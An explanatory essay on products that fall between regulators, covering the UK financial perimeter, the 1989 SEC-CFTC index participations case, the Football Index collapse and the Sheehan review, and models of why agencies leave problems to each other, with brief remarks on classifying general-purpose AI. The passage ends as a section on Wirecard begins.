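# Novel hybrid products that fall between regulators, and what they imply for AI oversight

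## How can a product end up with no effective regulator?

A hybrid product combines features that the law assigns to different regulators or legal categories. A contract that pays out when a share price rises can be both an investment and a bet, and a watch that reads its wearer's heart rhythm can be both a gadget and a medical device. Sometimes a hybrid product reaches many people while each regulator with a plausible claim on it either does not act or supervises only the harmless part. This creates a gap between regulators, in which a product causes or risks harm and no regulator in practice supervises the feature responsible. Many examples come from finance, where exchanges and investment firms constantly devise new contracts, but such gaps can arise wherever the law divides products among agencies.

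### Where a regulator's powers come from

A regulator cannot take up a problem just because it is serious. Britain has around 90 regulators, according to the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Who watches the watchdogs?* (2024), and the statutory ones have the powers Parliament gave them. In the United States, Congress sets each agency's authority in what Sharma and Rozenshtein's *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability* (2024) calls an "organic statute", a law that both grants and limits the agency's powers. Adler's *The Delegation Doctrine* quotes the US Supreme Court as saying that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers it.

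A regulator's remit is the set of activities it has legal power to supervise. In British finance, the regulatory perimeter is the legal boundary between activities that need a regulator's permission and those that do not. That regulator is usually the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how financial firms treat customers and markets. In its March 2026 perimeter report, the FCA stresses that Government and Parliament draw the boundary. The FCA can only recommend changes, which its chief executive does at a yearly meeting with a Treasury minister. According to the published record of the April 2026 meeting (HM Treasury, 2026), buy-now-pay-later credit comes under FCA oversight on 15 July 2026. Investment consultants, who advise pension funds and other large investors, remain outside the perimeter. The competition authority recommended in 2018 that the FCA supervise them, but the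 government announced in May 2025 that it would not legislate. The FCA still wants them brought inside the perimeter.

Section 19 ("The general prohibition") of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, Britain's main financial statute, bars anyone from carrying on a "regulated activity" in the United Kingdom without being authorised or exempt. According to the Act's official notes, a breach is a crime, and the offender's contracts may be unenforceable. A firm whose product involves no regulated activity needs no permission from the FCA and does not have to explain the product to it.

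A regulator may also oversee only part of what a firm does. Some British lenders and safe-custody companies, for example, must register with the FCA only under the money-laundering rules. The FCA can check how these firms guard against money laundering, but its conduct rules and consumer protections do not apply to them. A customer who finds such a firm on an FCA register could easily assume that those rules and protections apply.

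### Why the law sorts products into categories

Legislatures usually write separate rules for bets, investments, drugs, devices and vehicles, because the dangers differ and so do the tools for dealing with them. A drug maker has to produce evidence from trials before it can sell, a car maker has to meet standards for brakes and crashes, the seller of an investment owes buyers honest disclosure, and a bookmaker has duties towards people who cannot stop gambling. The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee heard that governments often created regulators in response to circumstances in one sector, or after an earlier regime had failed. The drafters of each statute had particular products in mind, and their definitions fit those products best.

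The product's category then determines its regulator, and the choice can depend on a few words. British gambling law defines betting very broadly. The definition, as the law firm Ashurst quotes it, covers bets on the outcome of a contest or any other event, and even on "the likelihood of anything occurring or not occurring". On its own, that would include a fair amount of ordinary financial trading. Section 10 of the *Gambling Act 2005*, *Spread bets, &c*, therefore excludes any bet that already counts as a regulated activity under financial law. (In a spread bet, the customer wins or loses more the further the result lands from a quoted figure.) The Act's official notes trace the exclusion to an order that lists "contracts for differences", which are roughly contracts for making a profit or avoiding a loss from movements in a price, an index or some "other factor" named in the contract.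 The FCA regulates products that meet this description, and the Gambling Commission regulates other bets.

Even when it is clear which regulator is responsible for a product, that regulator's rules may not cover all of the product's risks. The FCA currently regulates spread bets on sport, but it thinks a separate framework would suit them better because its own rules address the risks of investing and do not fully address the risks of gambling.

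Other statutes classify products by purpose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that in the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis, so its classification depends partly on the maker's intent.

General-purpose AI raises the same sorting problem because one model can screen job applicants, write children's stories and draft legal documents. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) argues that such uses share little that a regulator could target beyond technical properties like the model's size. The FCA already has to divide these models by use. A model that a firm deploys specifically to give financial advice probably falls inside the FCA's perimeter, while a general chatbot that someone happens to ask about a pension does not.

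### Four situations

A product can straddle a regulatory boundary and still have a known regulator. Prediction markets resemble both betting and trading because customers take a yes-or-no position on a future event. In Britain, the regulator depends on the event. The Gambling Commission covers contracts on sport or politics, and the FCA covers contracts on financial events. The FCA regards the ones it has seen as binary options (all-or-nothing contracts) and bans their sale to ordinary consumers. Products can lack an effective regulator in other circumstances, four of which are easy to confuse because they may look much the same to a customer.

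**No law covers the product.** Deposit aggregators are websites that place a saver's money with several banks. The FCA reports that this is not in itself a regulated activity, although how a site does it may involve one. A saver who also holds an account directly with one of those banks can exceed the limit of the national compensation scheme without knowing it. The FCA thinks that if the risk of harm became a concern, the activity might have to be regulated, which Government and Parliament would decide.

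**A law covers the product but no agency acts.** The FCA has found contracts sold as warranties or service plans that it believes are insurance, which would mean their sellers need authorisation. British legislation does not fully define insurance, and courts decide doubtful contracts case by case. The FCA is keeping the matter under review but says it is not a priority this year. Buyers of these plans may be no better protected than buyers of a product that no statute covers, but the FCA could act on the plans without waiting for Parliament.

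**Two agencies each think the other is responsible.** This is one form of remit ambiguity, or uncertainty over which regulator is responsible for all or part of a product. Outsiders find it hard to detect, and sometimes the agencies do too, because each can believe in good faith that someone is in charge. The closest example is the British betting platform Football Index. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Financial Conduct Authority took outside advice on whether the product fell within its remit only after the Gambling Commission had suspended the operator's licence.

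**When two agencies both claim a product**, the seller may win approval from one and then learn that the approval does not count. A 1989 American dispute shows how a court handles this problem and, unusually clearly, why hybrid products are hard to classify.

### The index participations case

The United States divides financial markets between two agencies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates securities, such as shares, which are usually claims on an enterprise's assets and profits. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, which are standardised promises to buy or sell something on a set date. Traders mostly use futures to hedge or speculate. When Congress created the CFTC in 1974, the House of Representatives proposed that the two agencies share authority where their fields overlapped. The Senate refused, according to the Department of Justice's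 *Brief For The Federal Respondent In Opposition*, and its version became law. The CFTC therefore has sole authority over an instrument that is both a security and a future.

The agencies soon fought over who would regulate options, which give the holder a right to buy or sell at a fixed price. They reached a deal while the case was in court, but the judges held that two agencies could not change their jurisdiction by agreement. Congress then enacted the deal almost word for word, giving the SEC authority over options on securities. It did not change who regulated other products that might be both securities and futures.

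In February 1988 the Philadelphia Stock Exchange asked the SEC for permission to trade a new contract, the index participation, and two other exchanges followed with their own versions. Roughly, if a share index stands at 300 and the contract has a multiplier of 100, the buyer pays about $30,000 and may borrow up to half of it. The seller doesn't have to own any shares, but must post collateral worth 150 per cent of the contract. Every quarter the seller pays the buyer a sum approximating the dividends on the shares in the index. On certain "cash-out" days the buyer can demand the current value of the index, so if it has risen to 330 the seller owes $33,000. The contract has no fixed end date, and the buyer can sell it on the exchange between cash-out days. A clearing house stands between the two sides and guarantees payment.

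The SEC approved the contracts in April 1989, and trading began in May. The Chicago futures exchanges sued with the CFTC's support, and the case went to the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago. In *Chicago Mercantile Exchange v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1989), Judge Frank Easterbrook described the task as deciding "whether tetrahedrons belong in square or round holes".

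Easterbrook reasoned that an index participation resembled a share in an investment fund from the buyer's side and an index future from the seller's. Like a fund share, it paid dividends, rose and fell with the market and could be held indefinitely. But there was no fund, and the buyer owned no part of any company. The buyer held only the seller's promise to pay the value of an index on a future date. The seller of an index future makes the same promise, and the cash-out days generally matched the expiry dates of the main index futures.

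The SEC had argued that the contract lacked two essentials of a future. The first was "futurity", since in the SEC's view the seller owed the current value of the index. The court disagreed, because the buyer could not compel payment until a cash-out day and the index's value on that day determined the sum. The second was mutual obligation, since both parties to a future have to perform later, whereas the buyer of an index participation paid in full at the start. The court agreed with the SEC about these facts, but another appeals court had already held that a contract binding only the seller could be a future. Courts at that time generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but here two agencies had each offered a reasonable reading of its own statute. The court concluded that the contract was both a security and a future, writing that "neither characterization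 can be called wrong". Because the contract was a future as well as a security, the CFTC had exclusive authority over it, which decided the case.

The SEC also argued that a ruling for the CFTC would kill a useful product, because the futures exchanges had shown no wish to trade index participations. But an instrument's legal category cannot depend on whether anyone wants to sell it. When the judges asked at the hearing, the SEC's lawyer said the CFTC could have approved the same contract in 1987 but not in 1989, because by then the SEC had asserted jurisdiction. The Seventh Circuit found no support in either statute for giving jurisdiction to whichever agency claimed it first.

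The futures exchanges and the CFTC won on 18 August 1989, when the court set aside the SEC's approvals. By the following Monday the Philadelphia and American exchanges had restricted trading largely to customers closing out their holdings, as the Los Angeles Times' *Ruling Prompts Limit on Trading of ‘Stock Baskets’* reported. By March 1990 trading had stopped in the United States and begun in Toronto, according to Treasury testimony collected in *Administration Statements Regarding the "Exclusivity Clause"* (1991). Easterbrook had doubted that the product would disappear, expecting some futures exchange to offer it if investors found it useful.

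Treasury officials, who were promoting a bill to loosen the CFTC's exclusive authority, blamed that authority for stifling innovation. The Department of Justice, in the same administration, thought the court had read the law correctly and said that hard evidence of a wider chill on new products was "difficult to come by". The dispute did end index participations, but the SEC had examined the contracts before anyone traded them and holders could still sell for cash after the ruling, so American investors lost only a product they might have wanted.

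## What happened with Football Index?

Football Index was a British website where customers bought and sold bets on footballers as if they were company shares. BetIndex, a Jersey company, ran it under a Gambling Commission licence from October 2015 until March 2021. After it failed, ministers asked a barrister, Malcolm Sheehan, to review how the regulators had handled it. His *Report of the Independent Review of the Regulation of BetIndex Limited* (2021) draws on about 4,500 pages of documents, including internal emails and legal advice from the Commission and the FCA. He had no power to compel evidence, and his terms of reference excluded the company's conduct and the question of which regulator should have been in charge.

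### The product

Customers, whom the site called traders, bought "shares" in a footballer. BetIndex described a share as a three-year bet that could earn small payouts called dividends. It gave no claim on the player or his club. At first BetIndex scored footballers each day on how often they appeared in online news, and paid a fixed sum on every share in the winner. From August 2017 it also paid dividends for performances on the pitch. A share still held after three years expired worthless.

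Customers could sell a share before its three years ended by putting it in a queue and waiting for another customer to buy it. When one did, BetIndex closed the seller's bet and wrote a new three-year bet for the buyer. Some sellers waited weeks, and in 2016 BetIndex added "instant sell", which let customers sell a share back to the company for less than the listed price.

BetIndex also had a great deal of control over prices. Each purchase raised the listed price by a fraction of a penny, and the company set its pricing formula so that prices fell faster than they rose, which let it profit in a declining market. In an example from its December 2018 business plan, the company issues 10,000 shares for £30,000 and buys them back for £25,000. It changed the formula 233 times between late March and December 2019. It could also create new shares and trade through its own account.

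The business plan, which Sheehan reproduces, gives the example of a customer who buys ten new shares in the Brazilian forward Neymar from BetIndex at £10 each. If she simply holds them, she has something very like a long bet. The highest match-day dividend in the plan was 12p a share, or £1.20 on ten, so she would need to win it 84 times within three years to recover her £100 from match dividends alone. Media dividends might help, but a Commission employee who studied the product in February 2020 thought dividends were so low relative to prices that the customer's real risk was a change in the share price.

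Suppose the price rises to £12 and she sells her shares to a second customer for £120. She has made £20, even if Neymar never won her a dividend. The second customer later sells to a third at £15 a share and makes £30. Then Neymar retires, the price drops to zero and the third customer loses £150. Leaving aside dividends and commission, the three customers have lost £100 between them, which is the £100 that the first customer paid and BetIndex kept.

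A Football Index customer staked money on events and could lose all of it, as in a bet. The customer also owned a share with a quoted price and could sell it at a profit, as with an investment. Every sale started a new three-year term, so a share that kept changing hands did not expire. Its price could therefore hold up for years, as long as new buyers kept arriving.

The site's vocabulary encouraged customers to think of shares as investments. Customers had a "portfolio", the site added new footballers through an "IPO", and the marketing sometimes called the platform a "football stockmarket". In September 2019 the Advertising Standards Authority, which regulates British advertising, ruled that a sponsored video had made the product look like an investment opportunity. One customer wrote on social media about using the platform for most of their future savings.

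But no fund backed the portfolios. BetIndex treated the money from new shares, after paying any winnings, as its own revenue, and the usual gambling protections covered only cash that customers had not yet staked. In February 2020 customers' shares had a total instant-sell value of about £115 million, of which BetIndex could cover around 15 per cent. The Commission was partly reassured by the pricing formula, which would cut prices in a mass sell-off, to zero if necessary, so that the company would owe very little. That might keep BetIndex solvent, but only because customers would lose what they thought they owned.

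### How the Commission licensed it

In 2011, before BetIndex had its licence, solicitors asked the FCA's predecessor, the Financial Services Authority, about an early version of the product in which customers would trade units in celebrities. The authority replied that the units were unlikely to be regulated investments, because they did not oblige anyone to pay anything. Football Index shares did oblige BetIndex to pay dividends, yet the company cited this reply when the Commission questioned the product's status in 2020.

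In November 2014 the Commission told BetIndex's parent company, Fame Ventures, to notify it before letting customers trade bets, because trading might require a further licence, and Fame Ventures agreed. In March 2015 Fame Ventures obtained a licence for a version of Football Index without resale. Three weeks later it told the Commission that it planned to add a queue for selling shares, and the Commission thanked it for the notice.

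Fame Ventures then set up BetIndex, which applied for its own licence in July 2015. The game rules in the application were almost identical to those from January and did not include resale. BetIndex later said that the firm preparing the application had relied on the old business plan and overlooked the April notice.

Commission staff had a good chance to notice the omission but missed it. They looked at the Football Index website twice in August 2015, when it appears to have already included the sell queue, and their guidance told them to check that the licence matched everything the operator would offer. The Commission told Sheehan that it considers every application afresh, but the official who handled this one wrote in 2019 that the operating model had not been significantly re-examined because it had been approved in the earlier application. The Commission issued the licence on 9 September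 2015, and the site opened in October with a main feature that the regulator had not assessed.

BetIndex did not notify the Commission when it added instant sell in 2016. In March 2018 it mentioned in a letter about its finances that customers could sell their bets. An information security audit, which the Commission reviewed that July, also recorded "major changes" to the game. The Commission did not follow up on either document. It told Sheehan that it did not use information security audits to look for product changes.

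In January 2019 BetIndex sought a licence for a related company to act as an intermediary on the platform. It enclosed the business plan with the Neymar example, which described a "mechanism for turning a fixed odds bet into a tradable instrument". Sheehan dates the Commission's discovery of the change to this application, but his chronology suggests it was gradual. In February the French online gambling regulator asked what BetIndex's business was, and the Commission's betting intelligence unit replied that BetIndex offered fixed-odds betting with an unusual appearance. The French official thought it was closer to currency trading. After this enquiry and another from the Football Association, the Commission asked BetIndex in March to explain how resale worked.

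BetIndex's gross gambling yield, roughly the stakes it kept after paying winnings, rose from £90,839 in 2015 to £15.5 million in 2018 and £39.4 million in 2019. Until 2019, the Commission classed BetIndex as a small operator and therefore relied mostly on the company's own reports.

### The dispute over contracts for differences

On 29 May 2019 the Commission asked the FCA whether the FCA should also be regulating Football Index. The answer depended mainly on whether Football Index shares were contracts for differences under Article 85 of the order that lists Britain's regulated investments. The *Gambling Act 2005* leaves these price-linked contracts to the FCA, so if the shares qualified, they were outside the Commission's remit even though they looked like bets.

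The lawyers disagreed about how much of the product to treat as one contract. The Commission's barrister advised in March 2020 that financial law probably governed either the buying and selling of shares or the whole product. By July the Commission had decided to treat the dividends as betting, which it could regulate, and the trading as a contract for differences, which it could not. This pointed to dual regulation, in which each regulator supervises its own part. In September the FCA instead treated a share as a single contract whose profit consisted of all the dividends it might pay, so the whole product was likely to fall within the FCA's remit. BetIndex's barrister argued that no part of the product fell within that remit.

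The product was also changing while they argued. BetIndex stopped buying back shares in March 2020 and later reused the name "instant sell" for quick sales to other customers. In January 2021 the Commission's barrister suspected that BetIndex's barrister had not seen the rules on instant sell. At a meeting that month, lawyers for the two regulators discussed whether changes to the trading system might explain the conflicting advice.

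The FCA's own position moved several times, as Sheehan documents:

| Date | The FCA's position | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2019 | Both regulators should authorise the firm, and the FCA hopes to write to it in October | The Commission |
| 5 February 2020 | The product may be a regulated investment, but the FCA may not pursue the case | FCA colleagues |
| 8 June 2020 | The case is not a priority and is very unlikely to go forward | The Commission |
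| 16 September 2020 | The whole product is likely to be inside the FCA's remit | BetIndex |
| 11 March 2021 | Instant sell and media dividends are probably inside, but match dividends may not be | The Commission |
| After a barrister's advice in May 2021 | No part of the product is inside | Sheehan's review |

The October 2019 letter never went out. The official handling the case had left on secondment, and nobody reviewed it in detail until January 2020. At that point the FCA's unauthorised business team, which pursues firms operating without permission, wanted to leave the case alone. Its members thought people used such products for entertainment and had historically tried to stay out of sports betting, even where financial law arguably applied. In March one of them wrote that the issue was "not really about the extent to which these activities fall within scope" but about priorities.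 The Commission's barrister objected in April that an activity's legal status did not depend on whether the FCA chose to regulate it.

The two regulators also came away from a phone call on 10 February 2020 with different understandings. The FCA says it told the Commission that it would not take the case forward, but the Commission believed that dual regulation was still the plan. No notes of the call survive, and in an internal email five days earlier the FCA had written only that this "may not be a case we take forward". The Commission later said that it had not suspended BetIndex in May 2020 partly because it thought the FCA had accepted responsibility for at least part of the product.

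BetIndex received the September 2020 guidance because the Commission had told it to contact the FCA. A different part of the FCA answered, contradicting the unauthorised business team, which had internally called the product out of scope in April. BetIndex disputed the guidance and in December asked the FCA to reconsider. The FCA's lawyers were still discussing the matter when the platform failed.

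The FCA told Sheehan that Article 85 was ambiguously drafted, and that a wide reading could have brought many leisure gambling products under financial regulation. Its final view may well be right. But from September 2019 until May 2021, it told the Commission or BetIndex at various times that some or all of the product fell or might fall within its remit. It never acted on that view. Sheehan rejected the suggestion that the Commission's supervision settled the matter, because one regulator's involvement could not determine the other's legal responsibilities.

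The FCA complained in turn that the Commission had withheld important information. Sheehan found no sign that the Commission had told the FCA about the formal licence review of May 2020, or about any financial pressure on BetIndex before 8 March 2021. The FCA said it would have given the case higher priority had it known. Sheehan considered that speculative and noted that the FCA could have asked for more information.

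### Why the Commission did not suspend the licence earlier

In May 2019 the Commission found that BetIndex had weak controls against money laundering and no alerts to identify problem gamblers. An enforcement official recommended another assessment within three months, but it did not take place until February 2020. The staff who carried it out doubted whether the product was a bet and concluded that the Commission would not have licensed it in its current form.

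In January 2020 a competitor warned that nearly £100 million of customers' money was at risk and compared Football Index to a pyramid scheme. It argued that customers' profits depended on more people joining, and that BetIndex could afford its growing dividend bill only by selling more new shares. The Commission decided the product was neither a pyramid nor a Ponzi scheme, because customers did not earn money by recruiting others, shares had a fixed life, and holders could win dividends whether or not anyone bought their shares. These were reasonable grounds for rejecting the label, but they did not address the warning that prices would collapse if growth stopped.

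Taking action could itself have caused such a collapse. If the Commission suspended the licence, customers would rush to sell, buyers would disappear and prices would fall. A Commission employee wrote on 12 February 2020 that a review or suspension could "have the opposite effect of what we are wanting to achieve". The employee suggested milder measures, such as stopping the launch of new footballers or requiring BetIndex to keep instant sell available at all times, but thought these also needed care because they could alarm customers.

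In March 2020 a senior group at the Commission decided against suspending BetIndex. The Commission also did not order BetIndex to stop accepting new customers, because it feared causing panic. Existing customers had a working market for another year, and new customers could still join a platform that the Commission would not have licensed.

The Commission opened its formal licence review on 20 May. On 16 July it told BetIndex that part of the product was outside its remit and gave the company 21 days to explain on its website which parts the Commission regulated. BetIndex contested the legal analysis, obtained more time and argued in November that changing the website before the regulators agreed would put customers at risk. In October it had told customers that it was talking to financial regulators about a licence better suited to its "market".

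The Commission also waited because it hoped that FCA regulation would give customers access to the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which can pay people when an authorised financial firm fails. But the FCA told the Commission in November 2020 that authorisation could take six months to a year, and it later told Sheehan that customers would not necessarily have qualified for compensation.

The fear of a run was realistic, as events in March 2021 showed, but the dilemma had worsened as the platform grew. In 2016, when BetIndex's yield was under £500,000, a suspension would have affected far fewer people. Sheehan concluded that earlier scrutiny would have given the Commission more freedom to act.

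### The collapse

The pandemic stopped English football in March 2020. On 18 March BetIndex suspended instant sell, leaving customers to find other buyers. When matches resumed, BetIndex tried to revive trading by raising dividends, first by about 30 per cent in July and then, in September, to roughly double the previous season's level. Its monthly dividend bill rose from £1 million to £2 million.

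Sign-ups did not recover enough. BetIndex had signed up 20,000 new customers in January 2020, but only about a tenth as many each month after the pandemic began. In October it replaced its old pricing system with order books, in which customers named their own prices. It also told customers that it had never been in a stronger financial position, but five months later it was insolvent.

On 5 March 2021 BetIndex announced that it would cut total dividends to about £550,000 a month from April. Share prices fell sharply, since lower dividends made every share less attractive to hold or resell. Three days later the company told the Commission that it wanted to suspend itself and restructure. That afternoon the Commission's lawyers asked the FCA whether it had reached a view, and the FCA replied that it hoped to have a final view after a meeting the next day.

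On 11 March BetIndex said it was going into administration, a British insolvency procedure, and would not let customers withdraw even their unstaked cash. The trust deed protecting that cash also appeared to cover dividends that customers had earned but not yet received. The company said it lacked the money to cover both, and its lawyers had warned the directors that they might be personally liable for overpaying some customers. At 17:15 the FCA sent the tentative opinion in the second-to-last row of the table. The Commission suspended the licence at 22:05, mainly because customers could not withdraw their cash, but it had no power to make BetIndex release the money.

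BetIndex had 278,585 customer accounts at the time. On 17 March customers' open bets had cost them about £124.3 million, but their displayed sale value was about £18.6 million, or 15p for every pound paid. Even that was optimistic, because it was based on the lowest asking prices. Sheehan values the bets at £6.8 million based on what buyers had bid.

The often-quoted £124 million is the amount customers had paid for positions they could no longer sell. It is not a precise measure of what they lost, because every share was due to expire within three years and the figure does not subtract dividends that holders had already received or profits they had made on earlier sales.

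### The recommendations and what followed

Sheehan thought the Commission should examine novel products more closely, even when the operator is small. Its existing approach gave more attention to a large bookmaker selling familiar bets than to a small company selling a new kind of product. He also recommended that the Commission check whether the product on sale matched the one in the application, and treat a significant mismatch as a serious failure by the operator. Other recommendations concerned the fairness of contract terms, the use of investment language, and faster decisions with earlier referral to senior staff.

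Gambling regulation normally protects only unstaked cash, on the assumption that people know a stake is at risk. To address the lack of money behind the portfolios, Sheehan asked the Commission to consider whether operators of long-term, tradable bets should hold extra liquid funds reflecting some of the value of those stakes. He also recommended that the FCA make decisions faster, be more consistent across departments and cooperate better with the Commission.

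The regulators had already signed a memorandum of understanding in June 2021, promising to share information and refer disagreements to executive directors. Sheehan welcomed it but pointed out that it had no procedure for cases where the directors also disagreed. He wanted a timetable, agreed written records of discussions, and a way to settle disputes, perhaps by referring them to the two government departments or to a jointly appointed barrister. The regulators then strengthened the memorandum.

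He said he could not determine whether different regulation would have prevented the collapse or the losses. But he thought clearer warnings from the start would probably have meant fewer customers and smaller stakes.

When the government published the review on 22 September 2021, the Gambling Commission (2021) announced that it would change how it regulated innovative digital gambling products. Its chief executive apologised, according to Vixio's *UK Gambling Commission Apologises After Damning Football Index Report* (2021). The Commission had referred the case to the Insolvency Service, the government agency that investigates failed companies. The Commission was still investigating BetIndex and reviewing the managers' personal licences.

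Customers began withdrawing some of their money after the High Court clarified, on 8 June 2021, how to calculate each person's entitlement to unstaked cash and accrued dividends. This did not compensate them for their shares, whose value remained a matter for the administrators and the courts. The law firm Leigh Day, which represented some former customers who were considering legal action, argued that the Commission should never have licensed a business that was bound to fail. However, the Commission's stated policy was not to assess whether gambling businesses were viable.

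Sheehan also suggested that the government's review of the *Gambling Act 2005* look at the boundary between the two regulators. The FCA hoped the review would lead to spread bets on sport moving to the Commission, but that had not happened by March 2026.

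## Why do regulators leave a product to each other?

The SEC and the CFTC fought over index participations, while neither the FCA nor the Gambling Commission took charge of the trading on Football Index. When it is unclear which regulator is responsible for a product, regulators can either compete for it or avoid it, and scholars of administrative law have tried to explain which to expect.

### How several agencies come to share one problem

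Legislatures often divide problems among agencies. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) opens with a joke from one of President Obama's speeches about the Interior Department being in charge of salmon in fresh water and the Commerce Department taking over in salt water. Freeman and Rossi dislike the usual term for such divisions, "redundancy", because agencies seldom do exactly the same job.

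Agencies can share authority in at least four ways. Congress sometimes gives two agencies nearly the same function. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, for example, both enforce competition law. Congress may also give agencies neighbouring products, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets safety standards for most foods while the Department of Agriculture covers meat and poultry. Some agencies with quite different missions have to cooperate on a task, as land managers and law enforcement officers do along the border. And some projects, such as a power line across federal land, may need the consent of several agencies, any of which can block them.

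Hybrid products mostly cause trouble when each agency has its own list of products to regulate, as in food safety. The lists work well until someone sells a product that belongs on two of them, or arguably on neither. American finance had both problems at once. Five federal agencies each supervised a sector, so several regulators could oversee a single product, while some nonbank financial firms escaped regulation altogether.

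A legislature may divide authority between agencies deliberately. Committees in Congress like to enlarge the agencies they oversee, and when several agencies share a problem, members can take credit for successes and blame somebody else's agency for failures. Divided authority can also be a compromise. Suppose lawmakers want vehicle emission rules that are fairly strict but tolerable for established car makers. An environmental agency alone might be too strict and a transport agency alone too lenient, so the lawmakers give power to both and expect a result somewhere in between.

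But much of this overlap is accidental. Marisam's *Duplicative Delegations* (2011), a study of American statutes that can reasonably be read as giving the same power to different agencies, finds that Congress mostly created these overlaps unintentionally or while pursuing other aims. They are hard to remove later because agencies and congressional committees both resist losing jurisdiction.

Gersen's *Designing Agencies* (2011), restating an argument from his 2007 work on overlapping jurisdiction, separates two choices a legislature makes when it hands out power. The legislature can give a field to one agency or several, and it can cover the whole field or only part of it. Two agencies' jurisdictions overlap when both have power over the same activity, and "underlap" when neither does. If the statute is unclear, nobody may know which is the case until a court rules. The FCA's advice on Football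 Index shifted between most of these possibilities.

### Why a second supervisor can weaken the first

There is a reasonable case for having two agencies watch the same thing. Freeman and Rossi give the example of an offshore oil rig, where a Coast Guard inspection may still find a fault if the agency in charge of drilling safety fails to enforce its standards. If two inspectors each miss a given fault 40 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both miss it only 16 per cent of the time.

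Gersen objects that this treats agencies like engine parts, whereas officials adjust their effort to what they expect from others. If each inspector in the example relaxes because the other exists, and so misses 70 per cent of faults, 49 per cent will get past both, more than one careful inspector would have missed. The legislature may find this hard to correct because it often sees only the joint result and cannot tell who slacked.

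Gersen also cites the political scientist Michael Ting, who modelled how agencies behave when their work overlaps. In Ting's model, adding a second agency tends to help when the agencies' aims are far from the legislature's. When their aims are close to the legislature's, each agency can rely on the other to act, and the outcome gets worse. If Ting is right, two consumer protection bodies that share the legislature's aims are more likely to leave a product to each other than two that don't.

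*Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003), by William Buzbee, gives the best-known account of why a problem gets neglected when many regulators could address it. On a shared pasture, herders graze too many animals because each keeps the profit from an extra animal while everyone bears the damage. Buzbee argued that shared regulatory authority leads instead to too little regulation. A regulator that takes up the problem bears the burden of regulating and may get only part of the credit, while one that ignores it can point to the others. Urban sprawl is one of his main examples, because it crosses so many local, state and federal boundaries that no government is clearly accountable for it.

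Agencies are also pressed to avoid duplicating each other's work. According to *Duplicative Delegations*, Congress and the White House have built a range of institutions that screen out duplication and push agencies to avoid it on their own. Freeman and Rossi cite Marisam's view that abdication is the most common result when two agencies hold the same power. This does no harm if one agency steps back and the other keeps regulating. However, an agency that has learned to avoid duplication may step back without checking that another agency is still regulating.

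An agency may prefer firm control over its existing work to taking on a controversial product that brings it into conflict with others. The Environmental Protection Agency, for instance, argued in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that it had no power to regulate greenhouse gases. In the early 1970s the economist William Niskanen argued that bureaucrats try to enlarge their budgets, which suggests that agencies should seek authority over new products, but Gersen finds the evidence for this mixed.

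If agencies do want territory, unclear boundaries might be useful. Gersen suggests that Congress could leave a boundary unclear on purpose, so that agencies build expertise to claim the territory. The danger is that agencies will race to be first, as the SEC seemed to do over index participations, where it stood to gain a new market on exchanges it already supervised. The FCA had much less to gain from taking on Football Index.

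A court can settle which agency is responsible, and American courts have tended to look for a single one. In *Martin v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1991), the Supreme Court presumed that Congress had given the power to interpret workplace safety law to the Secretary of Labor alone, though a separate commission helped to administer it. Gersen thinks this presumption can undermine useful competition between agencies. The presumption also does little for a product that every agency avoids. The futures exchanges could challenge the SEC because it had issued an approval, but when two agencies each wait for the other, neither makes a decision that anyone can appeal.

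### A model with two agencies

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how easily two sensible agencies can both do nothing. A product will do the public 30 units of harm unless an agency intervenes. An agency that intervenes bears a burden of 10 units in staff time, legal risk and political trouble. If neither intervenes, an agency suffers only if people hold it responsible, in which case it bears blame worth the full 30.

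Let *p* be an agency's own estimate of the chance that people will hold it responsible. Its expected cost from doing nothing is 30 × *p*. Leaving the other agency aside for the moment, it will intervene only if

30*p* > 10, which means *p* > 1/3.

Acting is clearly better for society, since spending 10 prevents a loss of 30. But suppose the law is so unclear that each agency puts its own chance of blame at 30 per cent, with a 40 per cent chance that the blame goes to the firm, the legislature or nobody. Each agency then expects to lose 9 by doing nothing and 10 by acting. Neither acts, even if both know exactly how harmful the product is, and the public loses 30.

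Inaction here depends on the possibility that some of the blame falls on neither agency. If one of the two were certain to be blamed, with equal odds, each would expect to lose 15 by doing nothing and would rather lose 10 by acting. Splitting the blame between two regulators is therefore not enough on its own to produce inaction. With four equally exposed agencies, each would expect to lose only 7.5, which is closer to the crowded situation Buzbee had in mind.

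Even at equal odds, though, each agency would prefer the other to intervene. If an agency thinks there is a probability *q* that the other will do so, its expected loss from doing nothing is 15 × (1 − *q*). This exceeds the 10 it would lose by intervening only if *q* is below one third. If the agencies cannot coordinate and neither has reason to go first, the stable outcome is for each to intervene with a probability of one third. Both then do nothing in 2/3 × 2/3, or four ninths, of cases. A mistaken belief about the other agency is enough to cause this, as when the Gambling Commission left a phone call thinking that dual regulation was still the plan.

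If the law names one agency as the owner, that agency's chance of blame, *p*, rises to 1. Its expected blame is then 30, so it intervenes. The other agency's *p* falls to zero, but this doesn't matter because the owner will act. The owner doesn't have to be the better qualified agency. A partial assignment would also work if everyone knew which agency was expected to act and that agency's *p* was above one third.

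The model assumes that the agency knows the product is harmful, and naming an owner does not provide that knowledge. An agency that sees only a 30 per cent chance of harm expects blame of 9 and waits, even if it is the sole owner.

Giving one regulator clear responsibility can also go wrong if firms get to choose the regulator. In *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, Camacho and Glicksman (2019) trace regulatory arbitrage in American banking, or shopping for lenient rules, to regulators having separate powers. A bank could end up supervised only by the weakest regulator, which overlapping powers would have made harder. Lee (2019) warns that reducing coordination work inside an agency can also open gaps between agencies that later lead to crises.

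### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company founded in Munich in 1999, joined the country's leading share index in 2018. On 22 June 2020 it announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in escrow accounts was missing, and it filed for insolvency within days.

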